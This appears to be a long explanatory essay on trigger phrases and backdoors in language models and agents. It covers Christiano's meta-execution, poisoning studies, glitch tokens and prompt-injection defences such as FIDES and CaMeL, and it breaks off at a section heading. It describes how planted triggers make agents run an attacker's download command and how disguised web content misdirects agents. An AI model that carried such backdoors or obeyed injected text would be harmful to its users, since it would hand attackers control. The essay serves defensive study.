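# Trigger phrases that make a learned agent fail, and random behaviour as a defence

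## What does it mean for an agent to fail on a trigger phrase?

A learned agent is a system that takes an input and returns an answer or an action, and that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Language models, which continue a text one fragment at a time, are the best-known example. Such an agent can behave well on almost everything people give it and still fail badly when the input contains one rare phrase. A trigger is any input, or part of an input, that makes the agent fail badly. Failing badly means that the agent no longer does even roughly what its users want, so a clumsy answer does not count.

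In October 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), illustrated the problem with an arbitrary "magic phrase". In his example, an agent fails whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire", though they contain no threat or argument that would explain the failure.

Christiano then considered a harder case, in which the agent fails when it merely thinks of the phrase. Someone reveals a message to it letter by letter. After "not playing so" appears, the agent considers possible endings, thinks of "solitaire", and fails at once, although nobody finished the sentence. A filter that scans incoming text for bad phrases would not help here, even if its builders knew which phrases to look for. Many current language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so they can think of a phrase fairly literally, by writing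 it in that reasoning.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to uncover such a phrase. Christiano estimated how many random questions a team could try on a human judge to find one that corrupts the judge's behaviour. One person writing a question every thirty seconds, full time, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He thought a team could cover the equivalent of 100 million with some deliberate selection for odd questions. But a vocabulary of 20,000 words yields eight trillion three-word sequences. Even if each of the 100 million questions contained a hundred sequences, with no repeats, the team would have covered about one in eight hundred.

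Christiano preferred to measure an agent's security by how difficult it is to find an input on which it fails, rather than by the share of such inputs. Attackers do not choose inputs at random, so even if a trigger phrase makes up only a trillionth of all inputs, its rarity gives no protection once somebody has posted it on a forum. If finding a bad input takes exponentially long, nobody will encounter one in practice. Rare failures also matter without an attacker, because any process that searches hard for outputs a judge will approve of tends to find the ones the judge wrongly approves, however few they are.

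Christiano admitted that this choice has a drawback, because difficulty is not a single number. A phrase that an outsider would need centuries to find is trivial for the person who planted it. He settled for asking that some reasonable notion of difficulty increase multiplicatively, so that each round of improvement makes an attack take roughly twice as long.

### Reliability and security

Christiano illustrated two patterns of failure with copies of himself. In the first, he imagined that on one day in a million he would feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, with nothing in particular setting it off. If many copies of him work together, more than one is very unlikely to have the urge on the same day, and the rest can outvote that one. Reliability amplification means combining several copies or runs of an agent in this way so that the whole fails less often than one alone. A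 run is one complete execution of the agent on an input, with fresh random choices.

If someone presents the copies with a clever argument that would persuade Christiano to sabotage the project, all ten hear the same argument and all ten vote for sabotage. Adding copies makes the group more consistent, but that doesn't help when the copies are consistently wrong. Protecting against this requires security amplification, which means using the agent to build a system for which harmful inputs are much harder to find.

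Reliability concerns an agent that fails occasionally on any input, while security concerns one that fails nearly always on a few inputs. The boundary is not sharp. If an input makes the agent fail independently in a third of its runs, a majority vote among enough copies can correct the failures, but if the agent fails in two thirds of its runs, adding copies makes the majority more likely to fail. The phrase "Not playing solitaire" makes the agent fail every time. Christiano's proposal tries to make that failure less frequent by dividing the message into small pieces handled by many copies of the agent, a scheme he called meta-execution, and having the copies behave somewhat randomly. The hope is that they would assemble the full phrase only in an occasional run, so that voting could correct the remaining failures.

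The defender is not allowed to know the trigger phrase. A sufficiently capable agent might discover its own trigger and learn to avoid it, but Christiano refused to count that as a solution, because the attacker may be cleverer than the agent and may know phrases that the agent would never find. Defenders of real models are in a similar position. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who knows neither the trigger nor its form, which could be a word, a literary style or a pattern of syntax. Unlike Christiano's defender, this one knows what the attacker wants to achieve, such as getting the model to answer harmful requests.

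### Planted triggers

Real models have triggers, and attackers plant some of them during training. A planted trigger is also called a backdoor. The attacker slips examples into the training data that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour, and the model learns the pairing along with everything else.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, planted four kinds of trigger in Llama2-7B, an open language model, each meant to make it insult the user. One was the meaningless token "cf", and another was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." The other two were a particular sentence structure and the prose style of another language model, so neither depended on a specific phrase. With a trigger present, the model was abusive in 84% to 96% of its answers, compared with at most 1.4% for a version trained without the poisoned examples. However, Kim and Lee poisoned a fifth of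 the training data, which is generous to the attacker.

The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest experiment up to that time on how little poisoned training data is enough to make a model fail on a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. According to Anthropic, a poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens (the fragments, often a word or part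 of one, that a model reads and writes). These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

To test whether the attack had worked, the team gave each model 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of the text it generated next. Perplexity is high when each successive token is hard to predict, as in gibberish. A rise of 50 was enough to indicate visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The larger models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

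Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. In a companion experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German on a trigger, and it kept writing in English when given similar-looking phrases. A tester who came within a letter or two of the real phrase could easily miss the problem.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless failure, however, and the study did not check whether the main backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used a clean training process to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads a script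 from the attacker's address and runs it, which effectively gives the attacker control of the machine.

One of their triggers was a file path containing the word "anthropic". The largest agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 runs on 92.7% of prompts with such a path. For the other trigger, a row of ten unusual punctuation marks, the figure was only 10.5%. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of harmless requests, and they did so in at most 0.06% of runs on the punctuation-mark tasks with the trigger removed. Their scores on capability tests matched those of clean models, so Hu and colleagues write that such an evaluation gives "no hint that the backdoor is present".

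The dose was 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, compared with about 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents. But the largest agent still misbehaved some of the time at a dose of about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier study's level.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A found trigger is one that nobody planted and that an attacker discovers by searching. The best-documented kind is the glitch token, which arises by accident from how developers build language models. Before text reaches the model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build that vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first but missing from the second gets its own token, which the model has barely been trained on.

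The most famous example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which gave Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) its title. They searched a wide range of models for under-trained tokens and tested each suspect with prompts that lead a model to repeat it. A normal token gets a high probability in this test, so they confirmed a suspect if its probability stayed below 1%. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo did not confirm "SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2, whose developers created the vocabulary, but they did confirm it in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokenizer and were trained on different text. Whether the string caused trouble depended on the model's training text.

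Newer models also have glitch tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and they tested the whole vocabulary of ten open models. In one of their examples, a model correctly identifies "fort awesome" as the name of an icon library, but describes "fortawesome", without the space, as a game about building forts. On average, 14.9% of each vocabulary failed. A token counted as a glitch if the model could not repeat it, spell it or count its letters, which is a broad definition because it includes minor errors such as miscounting letters.

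Most glitch tokens are not triggers in the sense used here, but some evidence suggests that a portion are. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models responded unsafely to 23.4% of them. When the researchers split the glitch tokens into more familiar pieces without changing the text, the rate fell to 6.1%, so the difference came from the tokens.

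Glitch tokens are also about the easiest triggers to find, because anyone with access to the model can try every entry in its finite vocabulary. A defender can do the same, and block or repair any token that fails. This search would miss a trigger made of several ordinary words, such as "not playing solitaire", because the phrase is not an entry in the vocabulary.

### Natural frequency and induced probability

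Whether a trigger phrase is dangerous depends on how it comes to appear, in ordinary use or through an attack. Its natural frequency is how often it appears in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking. Its induced probability is the highest chance, over all the inputs an attacker could send, that the phrase appears anywhere in a run, including in text the agent produces along the way.

One of the two triggers of Hu and colleagues, the row of odd punctuation marks, has a natural frequency of practically zero, so the attacker has to put it on a web page or in a message that the agent will read. The other, a file path with "anthropic" in it, is also rare across the world's computers, but it could easily occur on a machine at Anthropic, where the victim's own files would supply the trigger and the attacker would not need to send anything. Natural frequency therefore depends on which users one counts,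 and an average over all users can hide a target for whom the phrase is routine.

An attacker who knows the trigger phrase "not playing solitaire" can type it, so for an agent that reads its whole input, the phrase's induced probability is one, however rare it is in ordinary use. Christiano's defence leaves the trigger in place and tries to lower that probability. It would help little against a phrase like "one more", which would keep appearing in the agent's work even without an attacker.

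## How can an agent handle a message without seeing the phrase in it?

Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which each copy of the agent sees a small piece of the message and refers to the rest by pointers. He hoped the copies together would be more capable than a single copy and harder to attack.

### Messages, pointers and budgets

In this scheme, a message consists of some text and any number of pointers. Each pointer leads to another message or to a copy of the agent, and a copy that holds a pointer does not see what it leads to until it looks. Because messages can point to other messages, like computer folders that contain other folders, a short text can represent something very large.

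The first copy of the agent receives a question, such as "What should an agent in state {red} do after receiving input {blue}?" The words in braces are pointers. The copy sees only that line, and {blue} could stand for a single word or a whole book. The copy has four basic operations. It can open a pointer to see the text of one more message, start a new copy, ask another copy a question and see the reply, or reply to whoever asked it, which ends its own work. A question may include pointers that the asker has never opened.

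Copies do not change when they answer questions. If copy A answers one, the system keeps A as it was and adds a second version, A′, that remembers the exchange. The next question can go to either. A copy that reads "not playing" and later reads "solitaire" has seen the whole trigger phrase, even though the three words never appeared together. The system can avoid this by sending the second question to A, which does not remember the first.

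The group also produces its final answer one character at a time. A program asks the copies for the first character, then for the first character of what remains, and so on. It can identify each character by asking yes-or-no questions about the number that encodes it. In principle, the group could therefore send a reply that contains the trigger without any copy having read that reply.

Each copy has a budget of operations. In Christiano's example, the first copy starts with 10⁹, and each look or message uses one. A copy that asks another copy a question must give it part of this budget, and gets back whatever the other copy does not use. A copy that runs out must reply at once, though it may reply that it needs more.

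### One sentence, from characters to meaning

Suppose the message is "Anna is not playing solitaire", and the user wants to know whether Anna is busy. Christiano sketched the main stages of parsing such a sentence, and the gaps are fairly easy to fill in.

The first copy looks up what {blue} refers to and finds "the string with list of characters {c}". Without opening the list, it asks a new copy for each character whether that character is a space. From their answers it learns that the string has five words, of 4, 2, 3, 7 and 9 letters. It then describes the message as "the sentence with list of words {w}" and assigns a separate copy to read each word and answer questions about it. Other copies then build up the meaning of the message.

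| Job of the copy | What it sees | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Check a character | "n" | "not a space" |
| Know a word | "solitaire" | "a noun, the name of a card game for one person" |
| Join verb and object | a verb with meaning {v} and an object with meaning {o} | "is currently performing action {a}" |
| Apply the negation | a negating word and a property {z} | "does not satisfy property {z}" |
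| Join subject and property | a person {p} and a property {y} | "the assertion that {p} satisfies property {y}" |

The copy that answers the user receives a question like "Does the fact that {p} is not performing {a} suggest that {p} is busy?" It queries what sort of action {a} is, receives the answer that it is a pastime, and concludes that the message gives little evidence about whether Anna is busy. Separate copies have read "not", "playing" and "solitaire", and no copy has read any two of these words together.

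This also helps somewhat with Christiano's harder case, where merely thinking of the phrase makes the agent fail. The copy that reads "solitaire" may well think of playing it but has no particular reason to think of not playing it, and the copy that handles the negation has no reason to think of card games.

### What still gets through

Some copy has to read each word, so a single-word trigger reaches a copy in every run. Spelling the word out letter by letter may help with a glitch token, as Tang and colleagues found when they split such tokens into familiar pieces. But a copy must eventually identify the word for the group to use it.

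Copies also write new text in every question and reply, and a copy cannot avoid a phrase that it does not know is dangerous. If it finds the pointers cumbersome, it may open them and ask in plain English, "If Anna is not playing solitaire, is she busy?" The copy has then read the trigger and passed it on. An attacker could try to cause this with a message that never contains the phrase but that most people would use the phrase to summarise. Christiano hoped that the copies' own choices, including some random variation in their wording, would make this hard to arrange.

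One failure can cause others, because a copy that has failed may write anything in its reply, including the trigger. William Saunders, an alignment researcher who analysed the scheme, warned that a corrupted copy can try to spread the attack, and that the more copies take part, the more likely one is to be corrupted.

Splitting a message into words doesn't protect against a misleading argument, because the group eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano suggested splitting the judgement too, so that a copy would see "Does {x} follow from {a} and {b}?" and decide how to check such a step before looking at the contents of x, a or b. He conceded that an attacker might find an argument that stays convincing however abstractly the copies examine it. Attacking the system would then be no harder than finding that argument, however many rounds were added. Christiano struggled to think of a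 plausible example, and doubted whether an argument that survived so much scrutiny should count as an attack.

### How small must the pieces be?

In a later essay, *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano tried to explain why handling a question in pieces should be safer than handling it whole. Suppose every question has some complexity, and a single copy fails only on questions of complexity k_A or more. If copies can keep breaking questions into strictly simpler ones until every piece is below k_A, then no copy receives a question that makes it fail. An attack on the group would have to be more complex than an attack on one copy.

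To measure complexity, he imagined a person drawing questions at random by many different methods. If µ(Q) is the chance that question Q comes out, its complexity is k(Q) = −log µ(Q). With logarithms to base 2, each extra bit of complexity halves the chance. Half the time, the person draws some other question and picks one of the N subquestions that arise in answering it. A subquestion Q′ that arises from many questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on is therefore fairly likely to come out:

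µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

Q′ is therefore simpler than Q as long as Q contributes less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. With 16 subquestions per question, the threshold is 1/32, so a subquestion has to leave out about five bits about the question it came from. "When did {a} happen?" does this well, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. A question about the word "solitaire" could similarly come from any sentence that mentions the game. However, Christiano wrote of the formula that there was "no way that this is the right definition to use".

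Saunders described a stricter version of the scheme, which he called low-bandwidth oversight. Everything a copy sees, including other copies' replies, must come from a fixed, finite set of inputs. Saunders reports that Christiano thought a set of about 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ would probably be unsafe. Both figures are guesses about a careful, well-briefed human. The smaller one is roughly the number of questions Christiano thought a team could test.

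A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴ × 10⁴ = 10⁸ two-word sequences, which is exactly the safer figure. There are 10¹² three-word sequences, 10,000 times that figure, and 10²⁸ seven-word sequences, close to the size that Christiano considered unsafe. A copy that can receive only two words cannot be shown the three-word phrase "not playing solitaire", whatever an attacker or the other copies write. This holds only if the two-word limit applies to everything the copy remembers, and the copy could still think of the phrase by itself.

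Even two words may be too many, because the question about them is also part of the input. If a copy can receive any of a hundred questions, there are 10¹⁰ possible inputs. To get back to 10⁸, the designers would have to restrict one of the words to a list of a hundred.

They could also fill the allowance with the most likely passages, which would let copies read much longer pieces. Saunders estimated that 10⁸ inputs correspond to about ten words of typical English, because most random strings of ten words never occur in practice. But this set would exclude the trigger only if the trigger is rare. A common phrase such as "one more" would be in the set, though a team that can test the whole set would find it.

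### What the group can no longer do

A copy that sees two words at a time is safe from a three-word trigger but may be useless for the task. Wei Dai, who questioned Christiano about the scheme over several discussions, gave the example of translation. A fluent translator has learned from experience how sentences in one language correspond to sentences in another, but can use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence and letting a translation come to mind, which no copy is allowed to do.

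Christiano accepted this and proposed to break tasks down anyway. He expected translation to get worse, and thought the group might eventually know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He hoped that enough of these "impoverished" copies could still recover the lost ability by learning from outside sources, such as reference books and human experts. The group would then have to decide how far to trust those sources, which brings back some of the original risk.

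Wei Dai thought the loss went beyond language. People also rely on tacit knowledge to work out what a request means, what the requester would object to, and how to leave that person in control. An agent that learned these things only in small chunks would be too literal and would often miss ambiguity in a sentence. Christiano replied that many of the resulting errors would be failures of competence, as distinct from the agent working against its user. That distinction is fair, but an assistant that misreads instructions still serves its user badly.

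#### The lookup-table argument

Saunders pointed out that if a copy can receive only a finite set of inputs, someone could record its answer to each one and replace the copy with a lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a very large number of lookups in a fixed table could do a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth copies could do it. The scheme could still work, since ordinary computers also build complicated behaviour out of very simple steps. But the argument removes one reason for optimism, that human-like judgement at every step would keep the system sensible. The people who write the table, or the manual that the copies follow, would have to supply that judgement in advance.

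Christiano had already described such a table in *Universality and Security Amplification* and saw it as a possible advantage. If a table of answers to simple questions is enough for arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning, he wrote, then it is a "core" for reasoning that people could study and check. Such a core must exist if humans can reason about anything, since the table could answer every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. The hard part is finding a small one. A table also has a security advantage over a learned agent because it cannot think of a trigger phrase. If every entry is correct, this would remove Christiano's harder case altogether.

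#### Cost, and the reply from iteration

When Wei Dai asked for a worked example, Christiano described a procedure for a 20-word sentence about schoolchildren who could not sit still. A copy tries every way of splitting the sentence in two, asks other copies what each part could mean, and then asks which combinations of those meanings are plausible. The other copies handle each part the same way. If the group stores no answers, a sentence of n words needs 3ⁿ⁻¹ questions about the meaning of phrases. The sentence about Anna needs 81, and the one about the schoolchildren needs about 1.16 billion, which exceeds the whole budget of 10⁹ operations. Storing answers greatly reduces this number, because a 20-word sentence contains only 210 different stretches of consecutive words. But then a mistake about one stretch reaches every copy that asks about it.

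Christiano worked through only one branch of the procedure. He also doubted that it would find a second reading of the sentence that Wei Dai had in mind, unless the copies searched a very large database of similar expressions.

His main reply about the amount of work was that the group does not have to split everything into single words each time, because security amplification is meant to alternate with training. A group of copies first learns to handle sentences by splitting them into words. The developers then train a new agent to give the group's answers directly, so it can read a whole sentence in one step. Copies of the new agent can handle a thousand-word message by splitting it into sentences, without putting most of the text through the slow word-by-word procedure again.

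This makes the approach more practical, but its safety now depends heavily on the training step. The new agent reads "not playing solitaire" as a whole, so it is safe only if it learned to respond as the careful group would have, perhaps without having seen the phrase in training. Christiano acknowledged that amplification followed by training removes only the weaknesses that came from the original human, and leaves any that the learning process introduces. These include planted triggers. If someone poisons the new agent's training examples, it may acquire a trigger that the group never had.

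A group of copies can also behave badly even when each copy behaves well. Christiano's example was a group that asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Each question looks innocent, but together they make the group pursue a description that may be wrong, without leaving the user room to correct it. Christiano later added a note to his original proposal, saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work".

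### Planners that handle text by name

Developers have since built agents that use one part of the idea, the pointer, to guard against prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that an agent reads and obeys them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an arrangement that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model can use tools, such as sending email, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text and can store its answer in a variable. The privileged model passes the variable along by name without seeing its contents.

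*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built on this principle. If a user asks it to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planning model fetches the emails but sees only a name for them, such as `#read_emails_0`. It has the quarantined model summarise the emails stored under that name, then tells the messaging tool to send the summary, which the planner also sees only as a name. An instruction hidden in an email can spoil the summary, but it cannot make the planner choose a different tool or recipient.

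Some tasks require the planner to know something about the text. If the user wants a calendar entry only when an email requests a meeting, FIDES can let the planner see a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model. The planner then has two possible inputs at that step, compared with the 10⁸ that Christiano was willing to consider. Costa and colleagues did not measure how well this option works, because most of their test tasks did not need it.

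They tested several planners with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with hidden attacks. The counts of successful attacks exclude cases the benchmark misjudged, and the completion rates come from tests without attacks.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
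| Passes variables only | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| FIDES, without security rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |

Passing variables blocked every attack but reduced the number of completed Slack tasks by more than half. FIDES remained more useful because its planner could open a variable when necessary, but this also let 21 attacks through. When Costa and colleagues added rules that block risky actions once untrusted text has influenced the planner, no attack succeeded against any planner. Under those rules, the planner that read everything completed only 20% of the Slack tasks, fewer than the one that passed variables. Hiding text therefore makes an agent much less useful than it would be with no protection, but can make it more useful if strict rules are going to be enforced anyway.

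CaMeL, which also appeared in 2025, takes the separation further. Its planner writes a complete program from the user's request before anything reads the untrusted text. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), an interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before each use of a tool. The survey reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Twin Agent* (2026), however, found that with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL reduced the share of successful attacks from 41.5% to zero but also reduced the share of completed tasks from 61.9% to 30.9%. The test allowed CaMeL's planner only three attempts instead of the usual ten, which may account for part of the drop in completed tasks.

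The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so developers must document the format of every output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found this necessary for reasonable performance, though the work is modest and only needs doing once for each set of tools. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026).

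The loss is larger when an agent has to react to what it finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Since the planner never sees the screen, it has to write out in advance what to do in each possible situation. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The system retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models, although stronger planners improved the results considerably.

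Foerster and colleagues also showed that, under this kind of isolation, attackers could not add a step to the plan but could still influence which planned step came next by misleading the model that looked at the screen. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states the general rule that, with a fixed plan, untrusted text can affect a run only through the values that the plan computes with; a wrong value can still do a lot of damage.

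Other defences face a similar trade-off. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on five models and found that most either made the agent considerably less useful or were insecure, although some that restrict what an agent can do resisted the attacks. Attacks succeeded most often when the agent had to take its actions from the text, for example when the user asked it to do whatever an email says. A planner that cannot read the email cannot plan for such a request.

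These systems use pointers much as meta-execution does, but their designers were guarding against a different threat. They assume that the planning model works properly and that the danger comes from text it might read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states this assumption explicitly and attributes it to CaMeL and FIDES as well. A planner with a planted trigger would violate it. If the trigger appeared in the user's own request, or in a file path that the system treats as trusted, the planner would read it and could fail before the isolation had any effect. Hu and colleagues' trigger, a path containing the word "anthropic", could easily reach the planner this way.

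The isolation is also deterministic. If "not playing solitaire" arrives in an email that the system treats as untrusted, then in every run the rules keep the phrase from reaching a planner that passes variables. The quarantined model reads the whole email each time, so if the phrase makes that model fail, repeating the task does not help.

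## How does random behaviour change what the attacker must do?

Unlike these planners, meta-execution also relies on chance, because the copies randomly vary their wording whenever they write to each other. An attacker has to create a situation in which the copies are very likely to write "not playing solitaire" themselves despite that variation, because sending them the phrase is no longer enough.

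Christiano expected this to be quite a bit harder than sending the phrase, though his argument was informal. The copies can treat all input with suspicion and limit a stranger's control over the exact sentences they produce. Since voting can correct occasional failures, an attack matters only if it succeeds in a large share of runs.

### Why unpredictability helps

Computer scientists have long reasoned the same way about ordinary programs. *An introduction to randomized algorithms* (Karp, 1991) describes the choice of an algorithm as a game in which one player picks the algorithm and an adversary picks the input on which it performs worst. Running an algorithm that makes random choices is in effect picking at random from many fixed algorithms, and the adversary has to pick an input without knowing which of them will run.

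*Can noise have power?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a small example. A row of three digits, each 0 or 1, contains either one 1 or two 1s, and a program must guess which after looking at only one digit. If the program always looks at the first digit and guesses that it is in the majority, an adversary can put the minority digit first and make the program wrong every time. If the program instead picks which digit to look at randomly, it is right two thirds of the time, however the adversary arranges the digits.

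Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed about Yudkowsky's claim that noise has no power. Aaronson agreed that randomness never helps on average when the inputs come from a known distribution, because some fixed strategy always does at least as well as the random mixture. Randomness can help when an opponent chooses the input, and Yudkowsky didn't dispute that. So if triggers turned up only by accident, an agent with fixed habits of phrasing could be as safe as a random one. Random phrasing is useful because an attacker can study fixed habits and look for a message that, given those habits, leads to a trigger.

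### Defining and bounding the induced probability

Let x be the attacker's message, r all the random choices in a run, and T(x, r) everything that the copies read or write during that run. A phrase w appears in T(x, r) if some copy sees all of it. The induced probability of w is then

p(w) = maxₓ Pr_r [w appears in T(x, r)]

The attacker knows how the agent works and chooses the worst possible x, but must choose without knowing r. Suppose an attacker has 300 possible messages, and each independently has a 1 in 60 chance of making the phrase appear. An attacker who doesn't know r succeeds 1 time in 60, while one who can work out r beforehand and test all 300 messages in private has a more than 99% chance of finding one that works.

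No one can measure p(w) directly, because it is a maximum over every message anyone could send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It estimated the probability that each query makes a model behave in some unwanted way, then took the highest value among many queries. That maximum grew predictably as the number of queries increased. When the paper used 900 queries to forecast the maximum among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. But a language model generated those queries, and no attacker was adjusting them to the target, so the highest value in such a sample is only a lower bound on p(w).

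Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate by sampling. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, if a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n will almost always contain no examples, so sampling can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. The problem is even harder for a defender who doesn't know the trigger, because they have nothing specific to count.

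The defender therefore needs a bound that covers every phrase at once. Suppose a run has N places where a phrase could appear. Suppose also that, whatever the message and whatever the copies have already written, no phrase has more than a 2⁻ʰ chance of appearing at any one place. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

p(w) ≤ N × 2⁻ʰ

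The number h measures unpredictability in bits, and each extra bit halves the bound. Doubling the length of the run cancels the benefit of one extra bit. If a run used Christiano's example budget of 10⁹ operations and each operation created one place, 40 bits would keep the risk below one in a thousand. With 30 bits the bound would be 93%, which is too high to be useful.

Requiring this of every phrase is unrealistic, because any readable text contains some phrases far more often than that. For a particular trigger, the same argument gives N × q, where q is the highest chance of that trigger appearing at any one place. The defender can't calculate q without knowing the trigger, and so has to hope that the trigger is one of the many phrases with a tiny q.

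*Universality and Security Amplification* contains a measure that can bound how far an attacker raises q above its ordinary level. Christiano defined the complexity of a distribution of questions as the number of bits of selection needed to get it from a person's ordinary random choices. A distribution with a complexity of s bits can make any single question at most 2ˢ times as likely. Applied to phrases, this means that an attacker with at most 20 bits of influence can raise a phrase's chance of appearing at some place from one in a trillion to at most about one in a million. It is hard to show that the attacker is limited to 20 bits.

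### The solitaire example with numbers

In an illustration with assumed numbers, a copy expresses the idea that Anna is not playing solitaire by picking one of four wordings for "not", one of five for "playing" and one of three for "solitaire" ("solitaire", "patience" or "a card game for one"). If each wording is equally likely and the choices are independent, the copy writes the exact trigger with probability 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/60, or about 5.9 bits.

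If a run expresses the idea n times, with fresh choices each time, the chance that the trigger appears at least once is 1 − (59/60)ⁿ.

| Times the run expresses the idea | Chance of at least one appearance | Bound, N × 2⁻ʰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 15% | 17% |
| 41 | 50% | 68% |
| 100 | 81% | above 100% |

At 100 repetitions most runs contain the trigger, so voting among them would make failure more likely. An attacker can raise the number of repetitions with a message that describes a hundred people who are not playing solitaire. To keep the chance of a run containing the trigger at 1% over 100 repetitions, the copies would need about 10,000 equally likely ways to express the idea, or roughly 22 wordings for each of its three parts.

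A program could do less work by drawing one wording for each part at the start of the run and having every copy use it throughout. The trigger would then appear in 1 run out of 60, however many times the run expressed the idea. That run would contain the trigger repeatedly, but the other 59 would never contain it, and voting could deal with that. However, an attacker who knows several triggers and can watch the early part of a run could learn which wordings it uses and then aim for a trigger that matches them.

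### When the attacker can predict the choices

This defence depends on the attacker not knowing the random choices. Aaronson remarked that a program can draw its random numbers after seeing the input, though the timing should make no difference if the input doesn't depend on them. Drawing them late is still a sensible precaution, because nobody can leak or guess the numbers before they exist.

Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which calculates a random-looking sequence from a starting number. Anyone who learns the generator's state can calculate the rest of the sequence. A participant in *Can noise have power?* described a rock-paper-scissors contest for computer programs in which one entry worked out the state of the random number generator and played whatever would beat the next throw it produced.

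Attackers can also tamper with the random number generator. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes two such attacks on randomised smoothing, a defence that runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority answer. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings, so a defender can't rely on such tests to rule out tampering.

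An attacker may also learn the agent's choices as it makes them. An agent that researches a question online could send several searches to a site the attacker controls, and each one reveals some of its wording. Theorists have studied a similar situation in online algorithms, which must respond to each request before seeing the next. *On the power of randomization in online algorithms* (Ben-David, Karp and colleagues, 1990) showed that randomness has "severely limited" power against an adversary who adapts to the algorithm's earlier choices. Randomness doesn't help at all against the strongest adversary of this kind, according to *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* (Boyar, Ellen and Larsen, 2020). In the standard setting, a deterministic algorithm can match any performance guarantee that a randomised one achieves against this adversary.

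These theorems concern the cost of serving requests and do not apply directly to trigger phrases. The bound N × 2⁻ʰ holds even if the attacker sees every earlier choice, provided each new choice is still unpredictable given all of them. That requires fresh randomness at every step, which fixed wordings lack.

### How much do language models vary their wording?

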